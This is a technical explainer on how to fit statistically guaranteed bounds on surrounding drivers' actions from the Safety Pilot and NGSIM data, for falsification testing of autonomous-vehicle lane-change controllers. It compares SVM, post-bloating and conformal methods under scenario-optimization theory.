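Chen and colleagues took their lane-change data from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a US government trial of radio communication between vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They describe a database of more than 50 million miles. Most of the data cover only a vehicle's own motion, which is not enough for a bound that depends on the other car. Bezzina and Sayer (2015), in *Safety Pilot Model Deployment*, give separate figures for the two main collections, counted up to June 2014:

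| | Broadcast messages | Fully instrumented vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | nearly 3,000 | 115 |
| Trips | almost 4 million | 221,000 |
| Miles | 25 million | 1.7 million |
| Hours | nearly 900,000 | 64,400 |
| Contents | own position, speed, acceleration, turning rate, braking | also lane position, objects ahead, video from four cameras |

The vehicles broadcast their messages ten times a second. The 115 instrumented vehicles were 100 cars, eight trucks, three buses and four motorcycles. According to *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Data Infrastructure and Access* (Spradlin and Flannagan, 2022), a camera-based system on these vehicles measured the distance to the object ahead, how fast that distance changed, and the object's type. An instrumented car can therefore serve as the human-driven car behind. Its acceleration is d, and its measurements of a car moving in ahead of it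 are part of x.

The organisers recruited mainly parents of pupils at six local schools, followed by employees of the university's health system and engineering college, so the drivers are not a random sample of the public. Part of the recorded braking may also be a response to warnings, because some of the devices alerted drivers to an imminent forward collision.

Bezzina and Sayer also list many equipment faults. Some devices broadcast the wrong starting position or vehicle dimensions, and some transmitted without a satellite fix. An error in a communication standard put the message time stamps 34 seconds off universal time. A tester who combines these messages with data from another clock without correcting for the difference will pair each driver's action with traffic from about half a minute earlier or later. The researchers also flagged trips with problems such as a broken antenna,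 a blocked camera or a driver who was not a participant, and made a table of valid trips that excludes them.

The public can download two months of the data. The U.S. Department of Transportation removed the video and cut off the beginning and end of each trip to protect participants' identities. The file list in the department's *Safety Pilot Model Deployment Data* (2014) includes tables of objects ahead and lane position, so the published part can still be used to study lane changes. To access the full recordings, which show faces and home locations, researchers need ethics approval and the consent of the university team that holds them.

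### The US-101 recordings

The other source, the Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM), has the opposite strengths. Researchers filmed the southbound Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles on 15 June 2005 with eight cameras on a 36-storey building. Software then extracted the position of every vehicle on a 640-metre stretch for each tenth of a second, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007). The tester can see all the vehicles around a driver, including those behind and to the side. But the recordings cover only 45 minutes of one morning, while congestion was building, and a car travelling at 10 m/s is in view for only about a minute.

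The vehicle positions also contain errors. Coifman and Li (2017) note in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in data that most of the field relied on. When Coifman and colleagues extracted NGSIM trajectories again by hand, they found scale errors in the original conversion from camera image to road position. Their version includes 23% more vehicles and follows them over a 14% longer distance.

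Small position errors can greatly distort a bound on acceleration, because the tester has to calculate acceleration from three successive positions. At intervals of 0.1 seconds, an error of 5 cm in the middle position changes the result by 2 × 0.05 / 0.1² = 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. If the tester sets the bound at the highest recorded acceleration, these errors will determine it. Smoothing the positions first reduces the errors but also flattens real sharp braking and acceleration. The Ann Arbor vehicles reported their acceleration directly, which avoids this problem.

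### Newer datasets

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* is still available and covers US-101, another freeway near San Francisco, and two city streets. Much larger collections now exist, including the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Argoverse and nuPlan, which Rahmani and colleagues name among the major benchmarks. Cars fitted with sensors recorded these datasets in several cities, and the data combine the tracks of surrounding road users with detailed maps. They cover a greater variety of places and give more context for each action than either of the older sources.

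Waymo and Argoverse publish scenes that last only seconds, so a tester can't reconstruct whole trips from them. They also selected scenes for interesting interactions. This helps with rare situations, but the share of these scenes that falls outside a bound isn't a reliable estimate of the share in ordinary driving.

### Snapshots, segments and episodes

Chen and colleagues treat each snapshot as one sample. A snapshot is the simplest unit and gives the largest number of samples, N, but the guarantee then covers single instants rather than whole runs.

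Suppose the bound misses a share ε of snapshots and an episode lasts T steps. The expected number of misses per episode is Tε. The probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the expected number, so

P{ episode leaves the bound at some step } ≤ Tε

With ε = 1% and T = 100, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the misses were independent, 63% of episodes would contain at least one, compared with only 1% if every miss belonged to an episode that lay outside the bound from start to finish. A tester who doesn't know how the misses cluster has to allow for a miss in every episode.

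Consider episodes of ten seconds, recorded ten times a second, and suppose the tester wants at most 1% of them to leave the bound. For a single adjustable limit that every sample satisfies, the one-variable formula with β = 0.01 gives these requirements:

| Unit | Units per episode | ε needed per unit | Independent samples | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 100 | 0.01% | 46,050 | 77 minutes |
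| Three-second segment | 4 | 0.25% | 1,840 | 92 minutes |
| Episode | 1 | 1% | 459 | 77 minutes |

Both methods need about the same volume of recording. The 459 episodes must be independent of each other, but the data within an episode can be correlated to any degree. The 46,050 snapshots must all be independent. To be sure of that, the tester would have to take each snapshot from a separate encounter, which requires a hundred times as many encounters as the episode method. For a bound with 11 coefficients that always has a solution, the requirements rise to about 2,000 episodes or 201,000 snapshots.

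A tester can use episodes as samples without changing how the bound works. Each episode adds the constraint that all its snapshots lie inside the bound. This constraint is convex if each snapshot's constraint is convex. Fitting to 459 episodes therefore imposes the same constraints as fitting to their 45,900 snapshots, and with the same objective it produces the same bound. Only N and the meaning of ε change. With episodes as samples, ε refers to encounters like the recorded ones, in which a different driver or controller took the place of the system under test.

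Short segments are a compromise. They can show how an action develops over a few seconds, and motion planners can use them directly. A snapshot bound is hard to use for planning several seconds ahead, because the set of possible actions at each later step depends on what both cars do before then.

Chen, Rosolia and colleagues cut the US-101 recordings into more than 140,000 three-second segments and found 17 base trajectories that together approximate every recorded movement. They trained a neural network to score how plausible each base trajectory is in a given traffic situation. They then used a separate batch of segments to set a threshold for each base trajectory, equal to the lowest score the network gave it when a driver made that movement. Setting the thresholds is a scenario program with 17 variables, so the theory applies to it even though it doesn't apply to the network.

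With 15,946 segments in the second batch, the theory limits the miss rate to 0.19% at 99% confidence, and the researchers measured 0.093% on other data. With 63,786 segments, they measured 0.016%. They state a limit of 0.039% here, but their theorem gives 0.048%. At 0.016%, each neighbouring car would make an unpredicted movement about once every five hours. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues consider this too often for real self-driving cars, though they add that an unpredicted movement need not lead to a crash.

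### How many drivers are in the data

Successive snapshots of one driver are nearly identical, and a driver's habits persist throughout a trip and into the next. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions*, criticise traditional models for oversimplifying the differences between drivers. Those differences also determine how informative a set of recordings is.

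Suppose one driver in a hundred always accelerates hard when another car tries to merge, and nobody else does. The tester records 100 drivers and takes 100 snapshots of each. If we treat the 10,000 snapshots as independent, the one-variable formula with β = 10⁻⁶ gives at most a one-in-a-million chance that the fitted limit misses more than 0.14% of future snapshots. But the probability that none of the 100 drivers accelerates hard is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the limit then misses 1% of future snapshots.

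*Thinning* the data means keeping only some of the snapshots. Going from ten a second to one a second removes many near-duplicates, but a driver's remaining snapshots still reflect that driver's habits. To remove that effect too, the tester would have to keep one randomly chosen snapshot per driver and discard nearly all the data. Grouping is usually better because it keeps all of a driver's snapshots in the fit, where they constrain the bound, and counts them together as one sample.

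The instrumented vehicles in Ann Arbor, only 100 of which were cars, produced about 2.3 billion snapshots in 64,400 hours. If each car is one sample, a single acceleration limit that contains all the data supports the claim that at most 4.5% of new drivers would ever exceed it over a comparable period (β = 0.01). A claim about new trips by the same drivers can be much stronger, since there are far more trips than cars.

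In the US-101 study, a car moving at 10 m/s supplies about 21 segments as it crosses the filmed stretch, so the 63,786 segments are equivalent to about 3,000 cars crossing the full stretch. If each car were one sample, the thresholds would stay the same, but the claim would be that at most 1% of new cars make an unpredicted movement anywhere on the stretch. This would still assume that cars in the same traffic jam behave independently, which is not quite true.

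### Checking for dependence

To check whether grouping is necessary, the tester can fit the bound to data from some drivers and count how many of each remaining driver's snapshots fall outside it. If the snapshots are independent and all drivers behave alike, the counts should differ only by chance. When snapshots rarely fall outside the bound, the variance of the counts should then be about equal to their mean.

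Suppose 20 held-out drivers have 1,000 snapshots each, and 40 snapshots fall outside the bound, an average of two per driver. If one driver accounts for 36 of them and four others for one each, the variance across drivers is 64, or 32 times the mean. The 20,000 snapshots then estimate the overall miss rate only about as precisely as 620 independent ones would. The figure of 620 is rough because it depends mostly on one driver. It is good enough to reject the assumption that the snapshots are independent, but the tester shouldn't use it in the scenario formulas as if it were a real sample size.

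A random split of the snapshots will not reveal the problem, because the same drivers end up on both sides and the measured miss rate looks misleadingly low. The low miss rates on US-101 have the same weakness unless the researchers kept each car's segments together when they split the data. Comparing the miss rate under a random split with the rate under a split by driver quickly shows how much the bound depends on the test drivers also appearing in the data used to compute it.

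The same comparison works for sites. A tester can fit the bound on US-101 and test it on the freeway near San Francisco. If many more snapshots fall outside the bound there, the two sites have different distributions, and more footage of US-101 will not help. For a guarantee about new sites, each site counts as one sample. Even if the four NGSIM sites were chosen at random, a bound that contained all their data would only support a claim of ε = 68% at β = 0.01.

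### Rare situations

The miss rate is an average over all samples, so the rate in a rare situation can be much higher. If a situation makes up a fraction q of the samples, an overall miss rate of at most ε only guarantees a rate of at most ε/q in that situation, which is no guarantee if q is smaller than ε. The falsifier makes this worse because it steers towards the most dangerous states, no matter how rarely real drivers reach them.

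*Stratifying* the data means dividing it by situation and calculating a separate guarantee for each part. The tester should choose the divisions before looking at the actions, for example by the gap and closing speed at the start of each encounter. To keep the overall risk of bad luck at β, each of K parts gets β/K. The table below uses 10,000 invented, independent encounters, one acceleration limit per situation and β = 0.01 in total:

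| Situation at the start | Encounters | Guaranteed ε |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 30 m | 8,000 | 0.07% |
| Gap of 10 to 30 m | 1,700 | 0.35% |
| Gap below 10 m, not closing fast | 280 | 2.1% |
| Gap below 10 m, closing fast | 20 | 26% |

A single limit fitted to all 10,000 encounters would have ε = 0.046%, but for the last row this implies a bound of only 0.046/0.2 = 23%. Stratifying shows the tester where information about the dangerous cases is missing, though it doesn't add any.

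The tester needs 597 encounters of that kind to bring the last row down to 1%. Collecting them in ordinary traffic would mean recording about 300,000 encounters in total. It is quicker to search a large dataset for matching scenes or to stage them on a test track, although drivers who know they are in a test may behave differently. Until there are enough data, the tester can let the falsifier use anything physically possible in that situation, but some of the counterexamples will be unrealistic.

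Chen, Rosolia and colleagues had the same shortage. They also tried *conformal regression*, which uses errors on held-back data to set a margin around each of the network's scores. At a target miss rate of 1%, the margins for the 17 base trajectories ranged from 0.147 to 0.995, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute the large margins mainly to trajectories with very little data. With a margin of 0.995, the predictor treats a movement as possible in almost every situation.

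Within each part of a stratified dataset, the guarantee is still an average. Finer divisions bring it closer to a guarantee for every state, but leave fewer samples in each part. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues say that a guarantee for every state is much stronger and hard to achieve without assumptions about the distribution. A tester therefore has to stop dividing at some point and assume that drivers behave similarly enough within each part.

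## Fitting a bound on what the environment can do

After choosing the samples, the tester can fit the bound by picking a form for h(x, d) and adjusting its coefficients until S(x), the set of actions d with h(x, d) ≥ 0, contains the recorded behaviour and little else.

### Two unequal errors

A bound produces a *false negative* when it excludes an action that real drivers take, and a *false positive* when it admits an action that no driver takes. As with the crossing cars, the false negative is the dangerous error, because the test can then miss a real failure. A false positive only makes the test stricter, because a controller that withstands every action in a set also withstands every action in any subset of it.

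The chance constraint V(h) ≤ ε limits only false negatives, so enlarging the set after fitting never weakens the guarantee. But a set that contains every action also meets the constraint, so the fitting method needs a separate criterion to keep the set small.

A simulation by Chen, Rosolia and colleagues shows the effect of a set that is too large. They ran an autonomous car among three to seven other cars, each of which picked at random from the movements that a fitted predictor allowed. In 1,000 trials of 20 seconds, there were seven frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions, almost all of them after the other cars had boxed the autonomous car in and left it no safe move. The researchers attribute this to the predictor, which allows more than real drivers do, so that several cars each making an allowed but unlikely movement can trap the autonomous car in a way that real traffic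 rarely would. The collision counts alone don't show how many of the 27 crashes could happen on a real road.

### The support vector machine

Chen and colleagues fit the bound with a *support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a boundary that is linear in a chosen list of features. The bound has the form

h(x, d) = w·φ(x, d) + b

where φ(x, d) is a list of p features computed from the state and the action, w holds one weight per feature, and b is an offset. The features might include the gap, the closing speed and the product of the two. In the space of features, the boundary h = 0 is a *hyperplane*, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If the driver's acceleration d enters linearly and with a negative weight, S(x) consists of all accelerations up to a limit that changes with x.

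The classifier needs two groups of points. The *positive data* are the recorded snapshots. The *negative data* are environment actions that the falsifier has invented to make the system fail. In its essentials, the fit is this optimisation problem:

minimise ‖w‖ + C Σ s_j

subject to h(x_i, d_i) ≥ 0 for every positive point i,

and h(x_j, d_j) ≤ −1 + s_j, s_j ≥ 0 for every negative point j

The variables are w, b and one *slack* s_j for each negative point. The slack is zero if the boundary excludes the point by a clear margin, and it grows as the point moves further into the admitted set. The constant C sets the price of slack compared with the price of large weights. Without the −1, the solver could choose w = 0 and b = 0, which puts every point exactly on the boundary at no cost. The "L1" in the name L1 SVM refers to a penalty that adds up sizes instead of squares. (Anyone implementing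 the method should start from the version in the paper's appendix, because the main text prints the signs of the slacks inconsistently.)

An ordinary SVM treats both groups alike and will misclassify a few points of one group if this separates the rest better. This method treats misclassifying a recorded snapshot as the worse error, so it must classify every recorded snapshot (the positive points) correctly, however many invented ones it misclassifies as a result.

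An invented example shows the effect of the negative data. The only state variable is the gap between the cars, and the bound is a straight line, d ≤ b + w·gap. We ignore the margin and set C = 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The recordings contain four drivers, at gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 m. The falsifier has found that, at a gap of 10 m, the lane change fails if the driver behind accelerates at 0.4, 0.8 or 2.0 m/s².

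| Gap (m) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded acceleration (m/s²) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Tightest flat limit | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Limit fitted with negative data | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The flat limit admits all three invented actions. The fitted line excludes two of them but can't exclude the third, 0.4 m/s², because a recorded driver accelerated harder than that at the same gap. The fit therefore needs a slack of 0.1, and the tester learns that the controller fails against behaviour no more extreme than that of recorded drivers.

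At a gap of 40 m the line rises to 3.5 m/s², although no recorded driver exceeded 2.2. This does no harm, because none of the invented actions lies there. The negative data tighten the bound only in situations where the specification could be violated, so the bound suits one controller and one specification. A different controller may fail at 40 m, and then the tester needs new negative data and a new fit.

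### Several hyperplanes and several regions

One hyperplane is often not enough. If the lane change fails both when the driver behind accelerates hard and when that driver brakes hard, the bound needs an upper and a lower limit. Algorithm 1 in the paper fits several hyperplanes and admits only the actions that satisfy all of them. These actions form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. Each additional hyperplane excludes negative points that the earlier ones left inside. Every hyperplane must keep all the positive points on its admitted side, so the set shrinks without excluding any recorded snapshot.

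A polytope is convex, which is a drawback when drivers behave differently in different situations. For example, if drivers close the gap until the car ahead is halfway into the lane and then give way, a single polytope may have to be wide enough to cover both behaviors. Algorithm 2 divides the states into regions and fits a separate bound in each.

The best dividing point is usually unknown, so Algorithm 2 tunes it by *gradient descent*. It moves the point a small step in the direction that lowers the fitting objective, fits the bounds again and repeats. Fitting the weights for a given division is a convex problem, but choosing the division isn't, because moving the point puts some snapshots in different regions, where they constrain different weights. The search can therefore stop at a division that is better only than nearby ones. The theory of convex scenario programs also doesn't cover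 the tuned point. A tester can avoid this second problem by fixing the regions in advance or tuning them on a separate set of recordings.

### The guarantee for one hyperplane and for three

Theorem 1 applies the binomial tail Φ to a single hyperplane. For N independent positive snapshots and p features,

P^N{ V(h) > ε } ≤ Φ(ε; p + 2, N)

With p = 10, N = 10,000 and the right-hand side set to 0.01, this gives ε = 0.23%. The theorem is slightly looser than necessary. The bound has p + 1 adjustable numbers, and the fit always has a solution, because w = 0 and b = 0 with a slack of 1 for every negative point satisfies all the constraints. Campi and Garatti's formula then allows Φ(ε; p, N), which gives ε = 0.20%.

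Corollary 1 extends the guarantee to a polytope with M hyperplanes. A new snapshot falls outside the polytope if it violates at least one of them. The argument goes through an average:

1. Pick any small number η. For one hyperplane, V is at most η except with probability Φ(η; p + 2, N), and in that case it is at most 1. Averaged over all the data sets that the tester could have drawn, V is therefore at most η + Φ(η; p + 2, N).
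2. The average for the whole polytope is at most M times as large.
3. *Markov's inequality* turns the average back into a statement about a single data set. A quantity that is never negative exceeds ε with a probability of at most its average divided by ε.

The result is

P^N{ V > ε } ≤ (M/ε) (η + Φ(η; p + 2, N))

For three hyperplanes, the best choice is η ≈ 0.30%, which makes the average at most 0.95%. Dividing this bound by 0.01 for 99% confidence gives ε = 95%. The corollary then guarantees only that at most 95% of new snapshots fall outside the polytope, which is useless for testing.

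Most of the loss comes from the third step. Markov's inequality uses only the average of V, not the information in Theorem 1 about how rarely V is far from that average. Even the sharpest average available, 11/10,001 per hyperplane, leads to ε = 33%.

A *union bound* keeps that information. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, states this as a general rule for combining guarantees. If set k misses at most a share ε_k of new samples, except with probability β_k, then the intersection of all the sets misses at most the sum of the ε_k, except with probability at most the sum of the β_k. This holds however the sets depend on each other.

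With three hyperplanes and a total β of 0.01, each hyperplane gets β = 0.0033. Theorem 1 then gives 0.25% for each hyperplane and 0.75% for the polytope.

| Claim with 99% confidence, p = 10, N = 10,000 | ε |
|---|---|
| One hyperplane, Theorem 1 | 0.23% |
| Three hyperplanes, union bound | 0.75% |
| Three hyperplanes, Markov with the sharpest average | 33% |
| Three hyperplanes, Corollary 1 | 95% |

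The gap widens at higher confidence. For β = 10⁻⁶, the union bound gives about 1.2%, while Markov's inequality gives no limit below 100%. The tester can also divide the risk unequally. For example, the hyperplane for hard acceleration could get a smaller share of ε than the one for gentle braking, if there are enough data to support it.

### When Theorem 1 holds

The union bound holds only if the guarantee for each hyperplane holds, and that guarantee requires the objective function to be fixed before the tester draws the sample. *Scenario optimization with relaxation* (Campi and Garatti, 2020) uses an objective function that depends only on the design variables. It shows that the theory can still apply to an objective that varies with the sample if the designer minimises its worst value over the samples. The SVM minimises a sum of slacks, so it does not meet this condition.

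Theorem 1 applies if the tester chooses the negative points before collecting the recordings, because the sum of slacks is then a fixed function of w and b. Usually, though, the falsifier finds negative points by searching a bound already fitted to the recordings, so different recordings would have led to different negative points. The same happens within Algorithm 1, where the second hyperplane is fitted to whatever the first one left over. If the SVM also penalizes recorded snapshots close to the boundary, its objective depends on the recordings even when the negative points are fixed in advance. In all these cases the 0.75% figure is unproven, although it may still be about right.

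Campi and Garatti provide a theory for fits that have slacks on the samples themselves, and they apply it to several relatives of the SVM. *Support vector regression* is especially close to what a tester needs. It fits a prediction and a band around it, and solves

minimise γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ Σ ξ_i subject to |y_i − w·u_i − b| ≤ γ + ξ_i, γ ≥ 0, ξ_i ≥ 0

If y is the driver's acceleration and u is a list of features of the state, the band with half-width γ bounds what the environment can do, and the tester can fit it without negative data. But the band excludes some recorded behaviour, and it isn't tighter where the specification is at risk of being violated. A larger ρ penalizes each exclusion more heavily and widens the band.

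The share of samples outside the band underestimates the risk, because the optimiser tightens the band until its edges touch some of the samples. The count should also include the samples exactly on the edge. If 40 of 10,000 samples are outside and 12 are on the edge, the risk is around 0.52%, not 0.40%. Campi and Garatti derive upper and lower limits for the true risk from this count. The tester can try several values of ρ and compare the width of the band with the risk for each.

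The condition that the solution be unique is easier to meet. Wooding and colleagues note that adding a strictly convex penalty on the distance from a reference solution is enough, so the tester doesn't need a tie-breaking rule.

### A neural network with thresholds from fresh data

An SVM depends on someone choosing good features. When Chen, Rosolia and colleagues moved from one neighbouring car to a whole traffic scene, the SVM performed poorly on their description of the scene, mainly for lack of good nonlinear features. They used a neural network to find the features instead.

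A greedy algorithm found the 17 base trajectories for US-101 by adding trajectories until every recorded segment was close to one of them. Each base trajectory describes how a car deviates from driving straight at its current speed, so the same 17 work for slow and fast traffic. The bound in this study is a list of the base trajectories possible in a given situation.

The network has two hidden layers and 17 outputs between 0 and 1, one per base trajectory. During training, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues penalised low scores for the movement the driver made and high scores for the other 16. The penalty was larger if one of those other movements would have ended in a collision, assuming all the cars kept their speed. This has much the same effect as the SVM's negative data, because the penalties are largest for the movements that matter for safety.

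The VC dimension of a neural network is hard to compute, and the limits it gives on the network's error rate are usually very coarse. The researchers instead get their guarantee from the thresholds. They train the network on one batch of recordings, freeze it, and then set the thresholds on a second batch, a step they call *post-bloating*. In a new situation, a base trajectory counts as possible if its score reaches its threshold.

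However many weights the frozen network has, only the 17 thresholds depend on the second batch. They solve a scenario program that makes the thresholds c_i as high as possible while every recorded movement stays admitted. (The paper prints this as a minimisation, which would push the thresholds down without limit, but its description in words matches the maximisation.) For M thresholds and N₂ segments in the second batch, the theorem is

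P{ V > ε } ≤ Φ(ε; M + 1, N₂)

The researchers repeated the procedure with seven sizes of second batch and measured the miss rate on other data. The table adds two calculated limits to their figures: their theorem's limit for M = 17 at 99% confidence, and the theoretical limit on the average miss rate, 17/(N₂ + 1).

| Segments in second batch | Limit in the paper | Limit recomputed | Average, at most | Measured |
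|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,946 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.107% | 0.093% |
| 23,919 | 0.103% | 0.128% | 0.071% | 0.05% |
| 31,893 | 0.077% | 0.096% | 0.053% | 0.05% |
| 39,866 | 0.062% | 0.077% | 0.043% | 0.035% |
| 47,839 | 0.052% | 0.064% | 0.036% | 0.032% |
| 55,813 | 0.044% | 0.055% | 0.030% | 0.014% |
| 63,786 | 0.039% | 0.048% | 0.027% | 0.016% |

The first row agrees with the theorem. The limits in the other six rows are about a fifth too low and match a confidence of roughly 90% instead of 99%. This doesn't change the outcome, since every measured rate is below both versions of the limit. The measured rates are also below the average in every row, so the theory describes this case well. Because the program always has a solution, the tester could also use Φ(ε; M − 1, N₂), which lowers the limit in the last row to 0.044%.

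Chen, Rosolia and colleagues also considered combining the two methods by using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features for an SVM. The number of adjustable coefficients then grows with the width of that layer. With 100 neurons and 63,786 segments, the limit would be about 0.20% instead of 0.048%. They found that the combination performed about as well as post-bloating but was harder to implement, so they reported results only for post-bloating.

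### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also adjusts a frozen predictor with fresh data, but it usually needs only one threshold. The tester defines a *nonconformity score*, a number that is large when a sample fits the prediction badly. For an upper limit on acceleration, the score could be R = d − g(x), the amount by which the driver's acceleration d exceeds the acceleration g(x) that a model predicts in state x.

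Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the standard rule for the threshold. Compute the scores of m calibration samples, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the one in position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. The environment bound is then d ≤ g(x) + q, and a new sample falls outside it with a probability of at most ε. As in the thought experiment with one sample set aside, the new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions in the combined order. The rule needs at least (1 − ε)/ε samples, which is 99 for ε = 1%. With fewer, k is larger than m and there is no finite threshold.

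This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it is weaker than the nested one, P^N{ V > ε } ≤ β. With 99 samples, q is the highest score, and the probability that it misses more than 1% of future samples is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The nested guarantee with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01 requires 459 samples, the same number as for any single limit that contains all the data.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that the resemblance is no accident. Choosing q is a scenario program with one variable, in which the tester discards the r highest scores and makes q as low as the remaining ones allow. If the scores have no ties and the tester fixes r in advance, the theory gives an exact result:

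P^m{ V > ε } = Φ(ε; r, m)

The average of V is (r + 1)/(m + 1). Since this is an equality, the tester can calculate how many scores may lie above the threshold. Lindemann and colleagues list simpler corrections that raise the position k to obtain a nested guarantee. For m = 10,000, ε = 1% and β = 0.01, the choices compare as follows:

| Rule | Type of guarantee | Scores left above the threshold |
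|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | average | 99 |
| Exact formula | nested | 77 |
| Correction for small ε | nested | 59 |
| Correction from Hoeffding's inequality | nested | no finite threshold |

The Hoeffding correction adds √(ln(1/β)/(2m)) to the required share of scores below the threshold. Here it raises that share from 99% to 100.5%, which is impossible. The correction works well for moderate ε, but for a miss rate of 1% or less the exact formula is better, and it takes only a few lines of code.

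Chen, Rosolia and colleagues tried conformal calibration on the US-101 data as well, using 23,919 segments. In all seven of their settings, the measured miss rate was slightly above the target:

| Target | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 10.16% | 1.07% | 0.54% | 0.33% | 0.23% | 0.13% | 0.06% |

An average guarantee allows this, since some calibration sets give a rate above the target and others give one below it. The seven results also share one calibration set, so they are not independent evidence of a fault. But rare movements may have added to the excess. At a target of 0.04%, the standard rule needs 2,499 samples for each threshold. If each base trajectory relies on its own segments, 23,919 segments provide only 1,407 per trajectory on average, and far fewer for the rarest. Post-bloating handles this uneven mix better because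 its guarantee covers all 17 thresholds together.

Using the same margin q in every state is another drawback. If drivers are predictable on an open road and erratic in a queue, a single q is too wide on the open road and can be too narrow in the queue, even though it is right on average.

### Comparing the methods, and combining them

The sample sizes in this table are for ε = 1% at 99% confidence and assume independent samples:

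| | L1 SVM | Post-bloating | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the guarantee | about 2,280 (10 features, one hyperplane) | about 3,050 (17 thresholds) | 459, or 99 for an average guarantee |
| Other data | negative points | training batch | training batch |
| Shape of the set | flat sides in the chosen features | some of 17 fixed movements | constant margin around a prediction |
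| Guarantee | nested, if the cost is fixed in advance | nested | average or nested |

The SVM has the most useful shape for testing because, of the three methods, only its boundary changes in response to the falsifier's results. This also makes its guarantee the hardest to justify. The guarantees of the two calibration methods hold however much the tester experiments with the shape, as long as the experimentation ends before the tester opens the second batch.

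A tester can therefore use the SVM to choose the bound's shape and conformal calibration to provide the guarantee. The tester first fits the three hyperplanes from before to 5,000 of the 10,000 snapshots, using whatever negative points and regions seem best. A snapshot's score is the largest of −h₁, −h₂ and −h₃, which is positive if the snapshot lies outside the polytope and larger the farther outside it is. The tester then computes the scores of the other 5,000 snapshots, the calibration snapshots, and calls the highest score q. The final bound admits an action if h₁, h₂ and h₃ are all at least −q. If q is negative, every calibration snapshot was already inside the polytope, and the tester can leave it as it is.

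This bound depends on the second batch through one number, so the formula for a single variable applies and gives ε = 0.092% at 99% confidence. The union bound gave 0.75% with all 10,000 snapshots, and only under conditions that Algorithm 1 usually violates. However, the new set is larger, because one unusual driver in the second batch moves all three sides outwards, including sides that this driver never came near. The tester should first scale the hyperplanes so that one unit of h corresponds to a comparable change in behaviour for each. Otherwise, the side with the largest values will determine q.

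The second batch can be used for only one calibration. If the falsifier then finds a counterexample and the tester reshapes the polytope in response, the old q no longer gives a guarantee, and the new shape needs to be calibrated on snapshots that were not used in any earlier decision.

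## Searching for violations inside the bound and refining it

Once the tester has a bound, the falsifier looks for the run inside it that does worst on the specification. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write falsification as minimising robustness over the initial state and the input signal. An environment bound adds a constraint at every time step:

minimise ρ over x(0), d(0), …, d(T − 1)

subject to x(t + 1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)) and h(x(t), d(t)) ≥ 0 for every t

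Here ρ is the robustness of the whole run, x(0) must satisfy the initial condition φ₀, and the controller under test computes u(t). If ρ is negative, the controller fails against behaviour that the bound allows.

The last constraint is hard for existing tools to handle. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that nearly all falsifiers draw their inputs from fixed ranges, such as an acceleration between −8 and 4 m/s². With an environment bound, the range at each step depends on the state, which depends on every earlier action, so the range is unknown until the simulation reaches that step.

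### Projecting an action onto the bound

Chen and colleagues let the falsifier propose any physically possible action and correct it during the simulation. If the proposal d̂ lies outside S(x), the nearest action inside S(x) replaces it:

minimise ‖d − d̂‖² subject to A(x) d ≤ b(x)

Each row of A(x) and b(x) comes from one hyperplane of the bound, with the current state substituted for x. The resulting constraints are linear in d because the chosen features are. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers handle easily at this size.

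Suppose the action is a velocity (v₁, v₂) in the plane, and the bound has one side, 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≤ 0.2. The falsifier's proposal, (1, 0), exceeds the limit by 0.4. The projection moves it to the nearest point on that side, (0.76, −0.32). It leaves a proposal that already meets the limit unchanged. In the lane change, where the bound is an upper limit on one acceleration, the projection takes the smaller of the proposal and the limit.

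Because the correction happens inside the simulation, the falsifier still works with fixed ranges, and the tester can use almost any existing tool. But many proposals now lead to the same action, so the robustness often stays the same when the falsifier changes its proposal. Tools that learn from changes in robustness therefore get less information.

Projection also concentrates the search on the edge of the bound. With proposals between −8 and 4 m/s² and a limit of 1 m/s², a quarter of random proposals end up exactly at the limit. This helps when the most extreme action is the worst one. When the worst case lies inside the bound, as it can for the crossing cars, the tester should narrow the range of proposals so that more of them fall inside it.

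The nearest point of the bound can exceed the other agent's top speed, so the optimisation problem that finds it should also include the agent's physical limits. In states far from any recording, the polytope may contain no actions. The cautious choice is then to allow any physically possible action.

### The loop

The search and the fit take turns:

1. Search with only the physical limits on the environment.
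2. If the search finds a counterexample, select snapshots from it and label them negative.
3. Refit the bound so that it keeps every recorded snapshot and excludes as many negative ones as it can.
4. Search again, projecting each proposal onto the new bound.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a search finds nothing or the number of rounds reaches a preset maximum.

A controller that passes the first search needs no environment data. If a later search finds no violations, Chen and colleagues count the controller as verified under the fitted bound. If the rounds run out, the designers can use the remaining counterexamples to see how the controller fails.

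The recorded data can keep this loop from ending in a pass, even though it shrinks the set after every failure. In the earlier example with the straight-line bound, the refit could not exclude the failure at 0.4 m/s², so the falsifier can find it again in every round.

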